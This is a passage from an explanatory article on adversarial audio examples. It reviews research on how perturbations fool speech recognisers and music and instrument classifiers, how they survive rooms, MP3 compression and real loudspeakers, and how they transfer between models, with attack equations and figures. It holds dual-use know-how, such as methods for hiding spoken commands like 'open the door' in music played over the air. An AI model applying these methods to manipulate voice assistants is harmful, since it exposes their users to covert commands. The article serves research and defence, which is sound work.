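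Attacks face a harder test on systems that were not used to create them. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack transferred strongly to other recognisers and to audio language models. They also tested it on commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Like the feature-vocoder attack, it only causes transcription errors. The attacks that put chosen words into a transcript, from Olivier and Raj's to GhostPrefix, all used gradients from the target model or, in Ziv's case, from its encoder.

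## Do the attacks survive rooms, compression and a change of model?

In most of the experiments so far, the altered file went straight into the model that the attacker had used to compute the perturbation. Outside the laboratory, the file is usually compressed by a website, played through a loudspeaker into an echoing room, or given to a recogniser with different parameters.

### Why quiet perturbations break

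Minimizing the loudness of a perturbation tends to produce an example where the wrong answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small further change can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to change the transcript of ordinary speech stopped their examples from being transcribed as the chosen sentence.

The most detailed figures come from sound-event classifiers, which label recordings with sources such as "bus", "gunshot" or "cello". Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, attacked five classifiers from a competition with 41 classes of sound. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, then put the altered recordings through everyday changes. The table shows averages over the five classifiers and four attacks.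 (The remaining altered recordings got a third label, neither the attack's nor the right one.)

| Change to the recording | Altered recordings that keep the attack's label | Altered recordings that return to the right label | Clean recordings that keep the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbit/s | 92% | 8% | 100% |
| MP3, 48 kbit/s | 45% | 50% | 94% |
| White noise at 60 dB SNR | 81% | 18% | 100% |
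| White noise at 40 dB SNR | 32% | 64% | 98% |
| White noise at 20 dB SNR | 3% | 74% | 87% |
| Resampling to 16,000 samples a second | 42% | 48% | 86% |
| Echo of a large hall | 4% | 67% | 83% |

The perturbations were very quiet, at 50 to 56 dB SNR on average. Most examples survived added noise at 60 dB SNR, which is quieter than the perturbations. About two-thirds failed when the noise was at 40 dB SNR, which is three to six times the perturbations' amplitude.

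Attacks also survive better when the wrong label's probability is well above the right one's. DeepFool, an attack that steps just across the boundary between two labels, left the wrong label with an average probability of 0.35 and the right one with 0.25. A Carlini-Wagner-style attack was about as quiet but left the wrong label with 0.71 and the right one with 0.02. With noise at 40 dB, 44% of its examples kept the wrong label, compared with 16% of DeepFool's.

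Models also differ in which frequencies they rely on. Two of the classifiers had the same design, but one took the waveform as input and the other a log-mel spectrogram. Resampling to 20,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 10,000 Hz, defeated about 97% of the attacks on the waveform model and 72% of those on the spectrogram model. The mel bands are wide at high frequencies, so the spectrogram model probably relies less on that range.

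Subramanian and colleagues were testing examples that nobody had designed to survive anything. An attacker who expects a distortion can prepare for it.

### Optimising for the average distortion

The usual remedy is called expectation over transformation. Instead of minimising the loss on the altered recording itself, the attacker minimises the average loss over many randomly distorted versions of it:

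$$\text{minimize } \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]\quad\text{such that } \lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon$$

Here t is one distortion, such as a particular burst of noise or the echo of a particular room, 𝒯 is the range of distortions the attacker expects, and y is the target. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the algorithm draws a new random distortion at each step and follows its gradient. Over thousands of steps, changes that help under most distortions accumulate, while those that help under only one tend to cancel out. To survive the distortions, the target must lead the other possible outputs by a larger margin, which requires a louder perturbation.

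Carlini and Wagner used this method to make examples that survive random noise at −30 dB, about as loud as their ordinary perturbations. These examples needed about 10 dB more distortion, which would raise a typical perturbation's peak from 2.8% of the recording's peak to about 9%.

MP3 compression poses an additional problem because it rounds numbers. A rounded value stays the same when its input changes slightly, so the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression when computing the transcript, but when computing the gradient they treated its output as equal to its input, which is roughly true because a good MP3 file resembles the original. Individual gradients probably point in slightly wrong directions, but the errors average out. Making the attack survive MP3 increased the distortion by about 15 dB, which would take the typical peak to about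 16%. Carlini and Wagner give no success rates or numbers of clips for either test, so these figures are rough guides.

### Simulated rooms

A room adds echoes. Engineers describe them with an impulse response, r, the sound a microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker played a single sharp click. Every sample of a recording sets off its own scaled copy of this response, and the microphone receives their sum:

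$$t(x)[n]=\sum_k r[k]\,x[n-k]$$

An attacker can backpropagate through this sum. Qin and colleagues computed impulse responses for 1,000 simulated rooms that varied in dimensions, echo time, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one random room, then let it grow somewhat louder and required it to work in several random rooms at once. They tested the attack on 100 clips and 100 new rooms drawn from the same distribution.

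| Audio played in the simulated rooms | Exact transcript wanted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | What the speaker said | 31% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples, masked or not | Attacker's sentence | 0% |
| Examples optimised for rooms | Attacker's sentence | 63% |
| The same, with a masking penalty | Attacker's sentence | 50% |

In these rooms the recogniser transcribed the attacker's sentence correctly twice as often as it did ordinary speech, which, unlike the attack, had not been optimised for echoes.

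The 50% probably overstates how well the masked version works. Qin and colleagues could make only 81% of the room-proof examples quieter without losing their robustness, and the success rate appears to cover only those. If so, the rate over all 100 clips would be about 40%. They computed the masking threshold on the speech without echoes, because a room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor at each frequency. Most of the masked clips still sounded noisy, and listeners who could compare a clip with the original picked out the original 89% of the time, compared with 97% without masking.

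Without masking, allowing a louder perturbation raised the success rate only slightly, to 65%. Qin and colleagues say that their examples do not fully work over the air. A simulated echo does not include the distortion from a real loudspeaker and microphone, or other sounds in the room.

### Real loudspeakers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues had already attacked a recogniser over the air in *CommanderSong* (2018) by hiding spoken commands in songs. Their target was Kaldi, the partly traditional system that Schönherr and colleagues also attacked. According to Qin and colleagues, *CommanderSong* altered the songs significantly.

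Yakura and Sakuma did the same with DeepSpeech in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They averaged over echoes recorded in many real rooms, added random noise, and kept the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces well. They hid the phrases "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in two four-second clips of music. They played the results in a meeting room with the microphone half a metre away, and also broadcast them to a portable radio.

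For all six combinations, they found an example that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly in ten out of ten plays, by both routes. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate results of the search and reported the quietest one that never failed. Because they chose examples that had already worked, the "100% success rate" shows that such examples exist, but not how often a new one would succeed.

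The perturbations were also loud. The SNR ranged from 13.4 dB, where the perturbation has 21% of the music's amplitude, down to 0.2 dB, where it has almost the same amplitude as the music. "Ok google" needed the loudest perturbation in both clips.

In these early studies, an attacker could get a full sentence to work in a simulated room or a short phrase in a real one, and listeners could usually hear that something was there. The 2026 prefixes of Liu and colleagues did better, succeeding about 90% of the time at close range, but they play before the speech and so don't have to be hidden under it.

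### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

A different model is harder for an attacker to prepare for than a room. In the review *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tried to make transfer between models as easy as possible by using the recogniser's own second and third choices as targets, so that "Mary had a little lamb" only had to become "Mary belittled a lamb". Their later work reports that close to 0% of these attacks transferred, even between recognisers trained with the same data and settings. *SoK: A Modularized Approach* (2021) also reports that more than 17,000 examples made for one DeepSpeech model did not work on nine others.

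To find out why adversarial examples rarely transfer between speech recognisers, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, changed one part of a recogniser at a time. With DeepSpeech the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. So they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, that only transcribed the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies in exactly the same way, made adversarial examples for each and tested them on the other four.

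| Version of the small recogniser | Targeted examples that transfer |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 42% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording in place of a letter for each frame | 99% |
| 30 words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row in place of one | 4% |

The biggest obstacle to transfer is that a recogniser has to get a long series of outputs right. When it only had to choose one label, almost every example transferred. The result for four numbers is close to what multiplication predicts. If each number has a 42% chance of transferring, independently of the others, all four transfer 3% of the time. By the same reasoning, a sentence of 15 words with the same odds would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Real recognisers also have far more words to choose from.

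Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would resist existing attacks of this kind, because a recogniser needs a large vocabulary and long outputs to be useful. Within months, Abdullah co-authored a paper that found an important exception.

### What self-supervised pretraining changed

Many newer recognisers, including Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn in two stages. In self-supervised pretraining, the network learns from thousands of hours of untranscribed speech by predicting hidden parts of the recordings. It then learns to transcribe speech from a smaller set of transcribed recordings, a step called fine-tuning.

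Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, optimised 85 examples against Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, and used a third pretrained model to decide which version of each perturbation to keep. They then tested the examples on 12 other recognisers. At 30 dB SNR, the results depended heavily on how each model had been pretrained:

| Pretraining of the attacked recogniser | Number of models | Targeted success, by words |
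|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on the same kind of audiobooks as the stand-ins | 6 | 50% to 81% |
| Self-supervised, on other or more varied speech | 2 | 20% to 22% |
| None of this kind | 4 | 6% to 8% |

Success here is 100% minus the word error rate against the target sentence, so 81% means that the models transcribed most of the attacker's words, not that they transcribed 81% of the sentences perfectly. All eight pretrained models also got essentially every word of the original speech wrong, while the other four had error rates between 63% and 91%.

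The models differed in many ways besides pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues also trained versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 from scratch, with the same design and the same 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks but no pretraining. Examples made on fully fine-tuned pretrained models had a character-level success rate of 25% to 47% on separately pretrained models, but at most 11% on models trained from scratch. Between the two models trained from scratch, the rate was 19% to 23%, which is roughly chance, since two random English sentences match by about 15% to 20% on this measure. This is strong evidence that pretraining is responsible for the transfer, since neither the design nor shared training data was enough.

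Their explanation is that a recogniser trained only to transcribe can succeed using many different subsets of the clues in speech, so two such models may rely on different ones. A model that has to predict the sound itself needs nearly all the clues, so two such models will share more that an attack can exploit. A longer target should need more of this overlap. In a test on five small recognisers trained from scratch, Olivier and colleagues tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript, and this transferred 18% of the time. The explanation fits these results, but the researchers did not measure the overlap directly.

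The attack also needed a form of averaging. Olivier and colleagues left dropout on in the stand-in models during the search. Dropout is a training technique that disables random parts of a network at each step. Without it, the attack succeeded faster on the stand-in models but stopped transferring. Using dropout this way resembles expectation over transformation, with random variations of the model in place of random rooms. *SoK: A Modularized Approach* similarly argues that examples fail to transfer because they fit one model too closely. In its tests, 5 of 10 commands transferred to other models at a moderate SNR when made with a method that makes examples more robust.

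### Fine-tuned copies of public models

Transfer matters most when the two models are related. Many organisations take a public recogniser such as Whisper, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the new parameters secret. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects against attacks. They fine-tuned four public models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the fine-tuned models with perturbations computed only on the public versions, at an SNR of at least 27 dB.

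The average WER of the fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The same perturbations caused an average WER of 136% on the public models, so fine-tuning helped a little. The least affected model, a Polish version of Whisper large-v3-turbo, still rose from 9.6% to 68.4%.

Fine-tuning on more data barely changed this. In a separate test with two models and recordings of Polish parliamentary debates, Nafez and colleagues increased the training data from 30 hours to 1,000. The WER on clean speech kept improving, but the WER under attack fell by only 4 or 5 percentage points and stayed around 82%. This is probably because fine-tuning changes the public parameters only slightly, so most of the weaknesses remain.

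These attacks only garble the transcript. The best evidence on targeted attacks, which aim to produce a chosen sentence, again comes from Olivier and colleagues. They attacked versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 that shared a pretrained network but were then trained on 1, 10 or 960 hours of transcribed speech. The attacks transferred between these versions with a character-level success rate of 43% to 81%, which suggests that a secret copy of a public model could also be open to targeted attacks.

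Transferring attacks between unrelated recognisers remains harder. Semantic Gambit's perturbations did not transfer from Wav2Vec 2.0 to Whisper, and the 2026 attacks that did transfer between model families only caused transcription errors.

### Transfer between sound-event classifiers

A classifier gives one label per recording, and making the small recogniser do the same, with no other change, raised transfer to 99%. Yet Subramanian and colleagues found very little transfer between their five sound-event classifiers, even though they counted any wrong label as a success. Three of the classifiers came from one team and used the same spectrograms, and 5% to 10% of the examples transferred between them. The rate was about 3% or less for the other pairs.

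Examples made for the other models almost never fooled the one that worked directly on the waveform. The only success, one recording out of about 490 (0.2%), came from the spectrogram model of the same design. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that similar designs help transfer, but a single recording is weak evidence. The evidence that similar inputs help is stronger, because it comes from several pairs of models. The input also mattered in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), where adversarial environmental sounds transferred less between classifiers that used MFCCs than between those that used fuller spectrograms. This agrees with the effect of MFCCs in the small speech recogniser.

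The low transfer rates are probably due more to the attacks than to the classifiers. Abdullah and colleagues kept only examples that the stand-in classified with over 99% confidence, while DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. An example that stops working when a little noise is added is unlikely to fool a model with different parameters. Subramanian and colleagues did not test louder examples, or ones optimised to survive distortion, so their results don't show that sound-event classifiers are safe from transferred attacks.

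## How were music genre classifiers first attacked?

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) presented the first white-box attack on deep networks that classify music, about two and a half years before Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. Several teams had reported that neural networks recognised musical genres with over 80% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the networks had learned something relevant about music. Kereliuk and colleagues doubted that conclusion, and their attack was meant to test it rather than to study security. Sturm had already changed such systems' answers by trying random mild filters on the recordings. The new attack replaced this trial and error with gradients, which Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues had used on images.

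### The systems

Both attacked networks take a spectrogram as input, without mel bands or a logarithm. Each column comes from a window of 1,024 samples, or 46 milliseconds, and holds the strength of 513 frequencies. A new window starts every 512 samples, so each window overlaps half of the previous one.

The first network looks at a single column at a time. It has three hidden layers of 50 or 500 units, each connected to every unit in the layer before, and it outputs a probability for each of ten genres. In 46 milliseconds there is no rhythm or melody to detect. To label a whole recording, the system averages the probabilities over all N columns:

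$$R(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}P_n(k)$$

Here Pₙ(k) is the probability of genre k for column n. Kereliuk and colleagues call R(k) the confidence in genre k, and the system outputs the genre with the highest confidence.

The second network is convolutional, so it slides small filters across the spectrogram and responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. It takes 100 columns at once, about 2.35 seconds of music. Its first 32 filters span 400 frequencies but only four columns, because the overtones of a note spread over much of the frequency range. After each of the two convolutional layers, a pooling layer keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The system again averages the results over the recording.

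For some experiments, they used the first network only to extract features, following other researchers' published design. They computed the mean and spread of the outputs of its three hidden layers over five-second windows, then gave these numbers to a random forest of 500 decision trees that vote on the genre.

They trained these systems on two collections, the Latin Music Database and GTZAN. The Latin Music Database is a private set of 3,229 tracks in ten genres, and they used the first 30 seconds of each track. GTZAN is public and much better known, but it has serious faults.

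### What is wrong with GTZAN?

GTZAN, a dataset from 2002, contains 1,000 half-minute music excerpts, 100 for each of ten genres. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, counted 100 published works that had used it to test genre recognition, more than had used any other public dataset. GTZAN came without titles or artist names, and Sturm found that only five of the 100 works showed signs that anyone had listened to the music. One of the five reported that no artist seemed to appear twice.

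Sturm identified 919 of GTZAN's excerpts, with fingerprinting software and by hand. All 100 blues excerpts came from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae was by Bob Marley. Fifty excerpts were exact repetitions, and another 21 came from a recording already in the set. "Lady Marmalade" appears four times under pop. Sturm also compared the labels with the tags that last.fm listeners had given the same songs or artists, and judged 93 excerpts mislabelled. "Rapper's Delight", for example, is labelled disco. A perfect classifier would therefore agree with only about 94.5% of GTZAN's labels, so a system that scores higher may be worse.

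The repeated artists inflate measured accuracy more than the repeated recordings do. When Sturm tested five classifiers, removing the duplicate recordings lowered the accuracy of the most affected one from about 63% to 60% and barely changed the rest. Artist filtering, which puts all of an artist's music in either the training data or the test data, lowered the accuracy of the five by between 7 and 25 percentage points.

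Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer had recommended artist filtering eight years earlier in *Improvements of Audio-Based Music Similarity and Genre Classification* (2005), after seeing even larger drops. *A Closer Look on Artist Filters for Musical Genre Classification* (Flexer, 2007) then investigated the cause.

| Test | Music | Accuracy, artists shared | Accuracy, artists separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pampalk and colleagues | 729 tracks, 6 genres | 79% | 64% |
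| Pampalk and colleagues | 2,522 tracks, 22 genres | 71% | 27% |
| Flexer, comparing the sound of songs | 729 tracks, 6 genres | 76% | 59% |
| Flexer, comparing fluctuations in loudness | The same | 63% | 56% |
| Kereliuk and colleagues, random forest | GTZAN | 81% | 49% |

(In the 729-track set, always answering "classical" gives 44%.)

Collections like these usually file all of an artist's tracks under one genre, so a system that recognises the artist can get the genre right without detecting any features of the genre. The singer's voice and the producer's effects are the same from track to track, and are easier to detect than what reggae songs have in common. Flexer classified each test song by finding the most similar training song. When the comparison used MFCCs, which describe the sound, the closest match was by the same artist for 49% of the test songs. With patterns of rising and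 falling loudness, which capture less of how a recording sounds, the figure was 25%. Under artist filtering, the first method lost 17 points and the second lost 7, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

Artist recognition explains only part of the drop, because filtering also makes the task harder for a system that uses only musical clues. The nine blues artists include both Delta blues singers and zydeco accordionists, and a filtered system has to learn blues from about half of the nine and recognise it in the rest.

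Kereliuk and colleagues removed 70 duplicate or distorted files from GTZAN and separated the artists by hand. The accuracy of their random forest fell from 81%, which had matched published results, to 49%. A much simpler classifier that used MFCCs did slightly better. They also separated the artists in the Latin Music Database, where each network got 63%. They ran their attacks on these filtered datasets, so they measured the loss of accuracy from a more realistic baseline than the 80% in the literature.

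GTZAN is still in use. The genre classifier that Liu and colleagues attacked in *MAIA* in 2025 was trained on it.

### Spectrograms that match no sound

The networks take spectrograms as input, so the gradient shows how to change the spectrogram. An attacker who follows it will almost always end up with a spectrogram that no recording could have.

Each window's transform consists of 1,024 numbers, which give the strength and phase of each frequency. (The phase is the point in its cycle at which a wave starts.) But each new window adds only 512 new samples, because it shares the other 512 with the previous window. The full set of transforms therefore contains about twice as many numbers as the recording. These numbers have to be consistent with one another, and changing each column freely makes them inconsistent.

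AudioLabs' *Signal Reconstruction*, an online textbook chapter, illustrates this with a steady wave that has a click in the middle, cut into three overlapping windows. Setting the middle column of the spectrogram to zero is meant to remove the click. But the outer windows overlap the middle one, so the rebuilt waveform still contains some of the wave there, and its spectrogram has energy in the column that was set to zero.

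Griffin and Lim's 1984 solution is to look for a real sound whose spectrogram is as close as possible to the desired one. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* describes the usual version, which applies when only the strengths are known. The software guesses the phases, converts the spectrogram to a waveform and computes that waveform's spectrogram. It then keeps the new phases, restores the desired strengths and repeats the conversion. Because neighbouring windows share samples, each round makes the columns more consistent with each other.

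The original recording gives an attacker phases that are already nearly right. Kereliuk and colleagues kept these phases and found that a single conversion to a waveform and back was enough at each step.

### The attack

The attacker chooses a genre y and a limit on the size of the perturbation. The loss L is the cross-entropy of y, added up over all the network's inputs from the recording. Starting from the original spectrogram X, the algorithm repeats three operations:

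$$
\begin{aligned}
V &= X^{(k)}-\mu\,\nabla L\big(X^{(k)},y\big)\\
W &= \mathcal{P}\big(\max(0,V)\big)\\
X^{(k+1)} &= \frac{W+\nu X}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\lVert W-X\rVert_2}{d}-1\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line moves the spectrogram a small way in the direction that makes the chosen genre more probable, with a step size μ of 0.1. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would make the genre less probable, but its text describes gradient descent.)

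The second line makes the result correspond to a real sound again. It replaces negative values with zero, since a frequency can't have negative strength, and then applies the projection 𝒫, which attaches the original phases, converts the result to a waveform, and computes the spectrogram of that waveform.

The third line enforces the limit. The largest allowed distance from the original spectrogram X is d, which equals the size of X divided by 10^(SNR/20). If W is within that distance, ν is 0 and W doesn't change. If W is twice that far away, ν is 1 and the algorithm takes the average of W and X, which is exactly at the limit. Averaging two spectrograms can slightly disturb the agreement between columns again, so the final spectrogram may not correspond perfectly to a sound.

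The search stops when the confidence in the chosen genre reaches a set level or after 100 steps. The method is a form of PGD.

### Results

In one kind of test, the algorithm chose a random target genre for each recording and tried to make the network predict it. The target was the correct genre one time in ten, so a perfect attack would leave an accuracy of about 10%. In the other kind, the target was always a wrong genre, so a perfect attack would reduce accuracy to 0%.

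| System and music | Genre aimed for | Confidence required | SNR limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, GTZAN | Random | 0.9 | 15 dB | 49% | Chance | 23.0 dB |
| Convolutional, Latin | Random | 0.9 | 15 dB | 63% | 41% | 15.8 dB |
| Convolutional, Latin | Random | 0.5 | None | 63% | 28% | 11.2 dB |
| Single-column, Latin | Wrong | 0.5 | None | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
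| Convolutional, Latin | Wrong | 0.5 | None | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |

The attack reduced the random forest's accuracy to chance, even though it computed gradients only from the network that supplied the forest's features. This is a mild form of transfer, because the forest classifies music from the outputs of the layers that the attack disturbs. The accuracy also doesn't show whether the forest chose the genres the attacker wanted, since random answers would give the same 10%.

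The attack often failed against the convolutional network. If a failed attempt leaves the network's answer unchanged, an accuracy of 41% means that the network gave the chosen genre for about four recordings in ten, and 28% means that it did so for about two-thirds. The mean SNR in that test was 15.8 dB, close to the limit of 15 dB, so the limit probably stopped many of the attempts.

The last two rows allow the fairest comparison between the networks, since they had the same training music and the same accuracy before the attack. The single-column network got almost everything wrong after a perturbation with 1.3% of the music's amplitude. For the convolutional one, the successful perturbations averaged 33%, about 26 times as much, and a fifth of the answers were still right. (Kereliuk and colleagues also trained new networks on adversarial examples, which brought little or no improvement.)

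### Ten songs in ten genres

A further test used the algorithm to make the single-column network classify each of ten songs as each GTZAN genre in turn, again with a limit of 15 dB. With a required confidence of 0.5, all 100 attempts succeeded. The mean SNR was 34.5 dB, which means the perturbation had 1.9% of the music's amplitude. With a required confidence of 0.9, the only failure was in getting Willie Nelson's "A Horse Called Music" classified as blues, and the mean SNR was 26.8 dB, or 4.6%.

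Some of the results that Kereliuk and colleagues list for a confidence of 0.9 are:

| Song | Classical | Country | Disco | Hip hop | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossini, "William Tell Overture" | 30 dB | 29 dB | 28 dB | 24 dB | 25 dB |
| Willie Nelson, "A Horse Called Music" | 20 dB | 27 dB | 20 dB | 19 dB | 23 dB |
| Rolling Stones, "Wild Horses" | 24 dB | 25 dB | 25 dB | 22 dB | 26 dB |
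| Simian Mobile Disco, "10000 Horses Can't Be Wrong" | 31 dB | 32 dB | 34 dB | 33 dB | 31 dB |

Even for the right genre, the network seldom reaches an average confidence of 0.9 without a perturbation, so the amplitude required for the right genre is a useful baseline for the others. One would expect wrong genres to require more. Willie Nelson's song fits that pattern, since hip hop took two and a half times the amplitude that country did, but Rossini's overture mostly doesn't. Making it country took barely more amplitude than making it classical, and at a confidence of 0.5, making it disco (43 dB) took only half as much as making it classical (37 dB).

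Kereliuk and colleagues listened to the altered clips and found the changes "certainly perceptible" but very minor. The pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same. They judged this themselves, without testing other listeners, but put the clips online for anyone to check. Their judgment is consistent with later experiments on speech, in which people noticed many perturbations at similar levels.

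Most of the change is at high frequencies. In one example, a perturbation at 21.1 dB changed the predicted genre of the finale of Mozart's Symphony No. 39 from classical to reggae, but the altered spectrum is very close to the original up to the middle of the frequency range. This may be because the networks prepare their input by subtracting the average strength of each frequency in the training music and dividing by its typical variation. Music has little energy at the top of the range, so the variation there is small, and dividing by it turns a faint sound into a large input. The logarithm in DeepSpeech's MFCCs similarly allowed Carlini and Wagner to make faint changes in the quiet parts of speech that had a large effect on the input.

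In *Deep Learning, Audio Adversaries, and Music Content Analysis* (2015), a shorter paper on the same attack, Kereliuk and colleagues report that simple filtering of the input does not neutralise it, so filtering out the high frequencies is unlikely to stop it. They could also make the system label everything "jazz" or get every genre right, which shows that the attack can raise a test score as well as lower it.

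### Why was the convolutional network harder to attack?

Kereliuk and colleagues wrote only that they were studying why the convolutional network was harder to attack. Input size doesn't explain it, because the convolutional network receives 51,300 numbers at a time and the other network 513. Goodfellow argued that many tiny changes add up, which implies that the larger input should have made the attack easier.

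One possible reason is that 46 milliseconds of music contain very little evidence of genre. The single-column network may therefore give several genres similar probabilities for each column, so a small change to every column is enough to change which genre has the highest average. A 2.35-second excerpt contains more evidence for an attack to overcome. Pooling may also help resist the attack, because a small change affects later layers only if it alters the strongest response in its neighbourhood.

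The search probably accounts for part of the difference. The last test set no limit on how loud the perturbation could be, so in principle the algorithm could have replaced any song with one from another genre. A solution therefore existed for practically every recording, yet the network still classified 21% correctly. For those recordings, the algorithm must have run out of steps or got stuck. It used the same step size for both networks, and a step size that suits one can be far too small or too large for the other.

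The same doubt applies to the loudness of the successful perturbations. The algorithm stops at the first one that reaches the required confidence, whereas Carlini and Wagner's search goes on to look for quieter ones. The 9.6 dB figure is therefore the level at which the algorithm stopped, and a better search might have found much quieter perturbations. Testing several step sizes, more steps and random restarts would show how much of the resistance comes from the network rather than the search. Kereliuk and colleagues did not report such a test, and they claimed only that convolutional networks were more robust to "this adversary".

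## How can an instrument classifier be made to name any instrument?

Kereliuk and colleagues found a convolutional genre classifier much harder to fool than a simpler network, but this may have been because their search for adversarial examples was too weak. Five years later, Prinz and Flexer attacked a convolutional instrument classifier and changed its label for most clips with perturbations of about 1% of the recording's amplitude, so convolution alone gives little protection. The journal version of their work, *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, revises some of the figures and adds an attack on a music recommender.

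There is little to gain from making a classifier label a gong as an accordion, but Prinz and Flexer wanted to find out whether a classifier with a good test score really recognises instruments.

### The recordings

The clips come from Freesound, a website where people share sounds they have recorded. Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues (2019), in *Audio tagging with noisy labels and minimal supervision*, prepared 4,970 Freesound clips as training data for a competition, with labels that people had checked by listening. Prinz and Flexer used the 799 clips that have exactly one of 12 musical labels. Two labels are for singing (male and female) and three are for guitars (acoustic, electric and bass). The others are accordion, harmonica, glockenspiel, marimba or xylophone, gong, hi-hat and bass drum.

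The clips last from 0.3 to 29 seconds, with a median of 3.3, and most contain a single note, instrument or voice. This makes the test cleaner than one on genres, because people are less likely to disagree about whether a sound is a gong than about whether a song is disco. It also leaves little sound to mask a perturbation.

Prinz and Flexer trained the network on 599 clips and tested it on the other 200. It named the right instrument for 83.5% of the test clips. That figure may be somewhat too high, because they also used those 200 clips to tune the network. To check that this hadn't made the attacks look easier, they repeated the experiments for the journal version with separate clips for tuning and testing, and got very similar results.

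The split may have another flaw. Fonseca and colleagues put all of an uploader's clips into either the training data or the test data, so that a system could not score higher by having trained on the same person's recordings. Prinz and Flexer took all their clips from the training data and don't mention separating the uploaders again. If they split the clips at random, the network may have learned to recognise some people's instruments and microphones, much as genre classifiers learn to recognise artists. Its accuracy on clips from new uploaders would then be lower than 83.5%, though the attacks would still have changed as many of its answers.

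### The classifier

The network works on a log-mel spectrogram with 100 mel bands between 40 and 8,000 Hz. Each column covers 128 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 32 milliseconds. The software rescales the bands so that, over the training data, each averages zero and all have the same variance. Convolutional layers turn the rescaled spectrogram into scores for the 12 instruments at many times and frequencies. For each instrument, the network averages the scores over frequency and takes the highest average over time. Softmax turns the 12 results into probabilities.

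The instrument classifier keeps each instrument's highest score over the clip, which probably helps an attacker. One moment that strongly resembles an accordion can be enough, as long as its accordion score beats the real instrument's highest score. Kereliuk's genre classifiers averaged their answers over the whole recording, so the attack had to change the evidence throughout.

Prinz and Flexer built the spectrogram calculation into the network as a differentiable first layer, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with DeepSpeech's MFCCs. The gradient therefore reaches the individual samples, and δ is itself a waveform. They don't need the repair that Kereliuk and colleagues had to make after every step, because adding δ to the original samples always gives a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

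### Four attacks

The experiments compare four ways of choosing the perturbation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{FGSM:}\quad & \delta=\lambda\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)\\
\text{PGD:}\quad & \text{maximise } L(f(x+\delta),y)\\
\text{Squared-size:}\quad & \text{minimise } \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,L(f(x+\delta),t)\\
\text{Multi-scale:}\quad & \text{minimise } L_{\text{spec}}(x,x+\delta)+\alpha\,L(f(x+\delta),t)
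\end{aligned}
$$

L is the cross-entropy, y is the correct instrument, and t is the instrument the attacker chose. FGSM and PGD are untargeted, and the other two attacks are targeted. All except FGSM take up to 500 steps and keep every sample of δ between −ε and +ε.

FGSM changes every sample by the same amount, λ, however little that sample affects the classifier's output. PGD can correct its direction at each step, but nothing in its objective makes the perturbation quieter than the limit requires.

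The squared-size attack is Carlini and Wagner's objective with the cross-entropy in place of the CTC loss, because the classifier outputs one label and not a text. Its first term pulls every sample of the perturbation back towards zero. The two terms balance when, for each sample n,

$$\delta_n=-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_n}$$

A search that reaches this balance changes the samples that strongly affect the classifier and barely changes the others. A larger α allows a louder perturbation.

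Unlike Carlini and Wagner, Prinz and Flexer stopped each search as soon as the label changed. They also used the same α and ε for all the clips in a test, although a smaller perturbation could have been enough for an easy clip. The perturbations they report were therefore loud enough to work, but a more patient attacker could probably make them quieter.

### Comparing spectrograms instead of samples

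The squared size of δ is a poor measure of how different two recordings sound. *Latent Space Explorations of Singing Voice Synthesis using DDSP* (2021) advises against comparing sounds sample by sample, because two similar waveforms can sound very different. A large δ can also be inaudible. Reversing the sign of every sample in a recording doesn't change how it sounds, but δ is then −2x, which has twice the amplitude of the recording. The resulting SNR of −6 dB would normally mean that the noise was louder than the music.

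The fourth attack therefore compares spectrograms. It uses the multi-scale spectral loss of Engel, Hantrakul and colleagues (2020), in *DDSP*, a software library that combines neural networks with conventional synthesisers:

$$L_{\text{spec}}=\sum_i \lVert X_i-\hat X_i\rVert_1+\lVert \log X_i-\log \hat X_i\rVert_1$$

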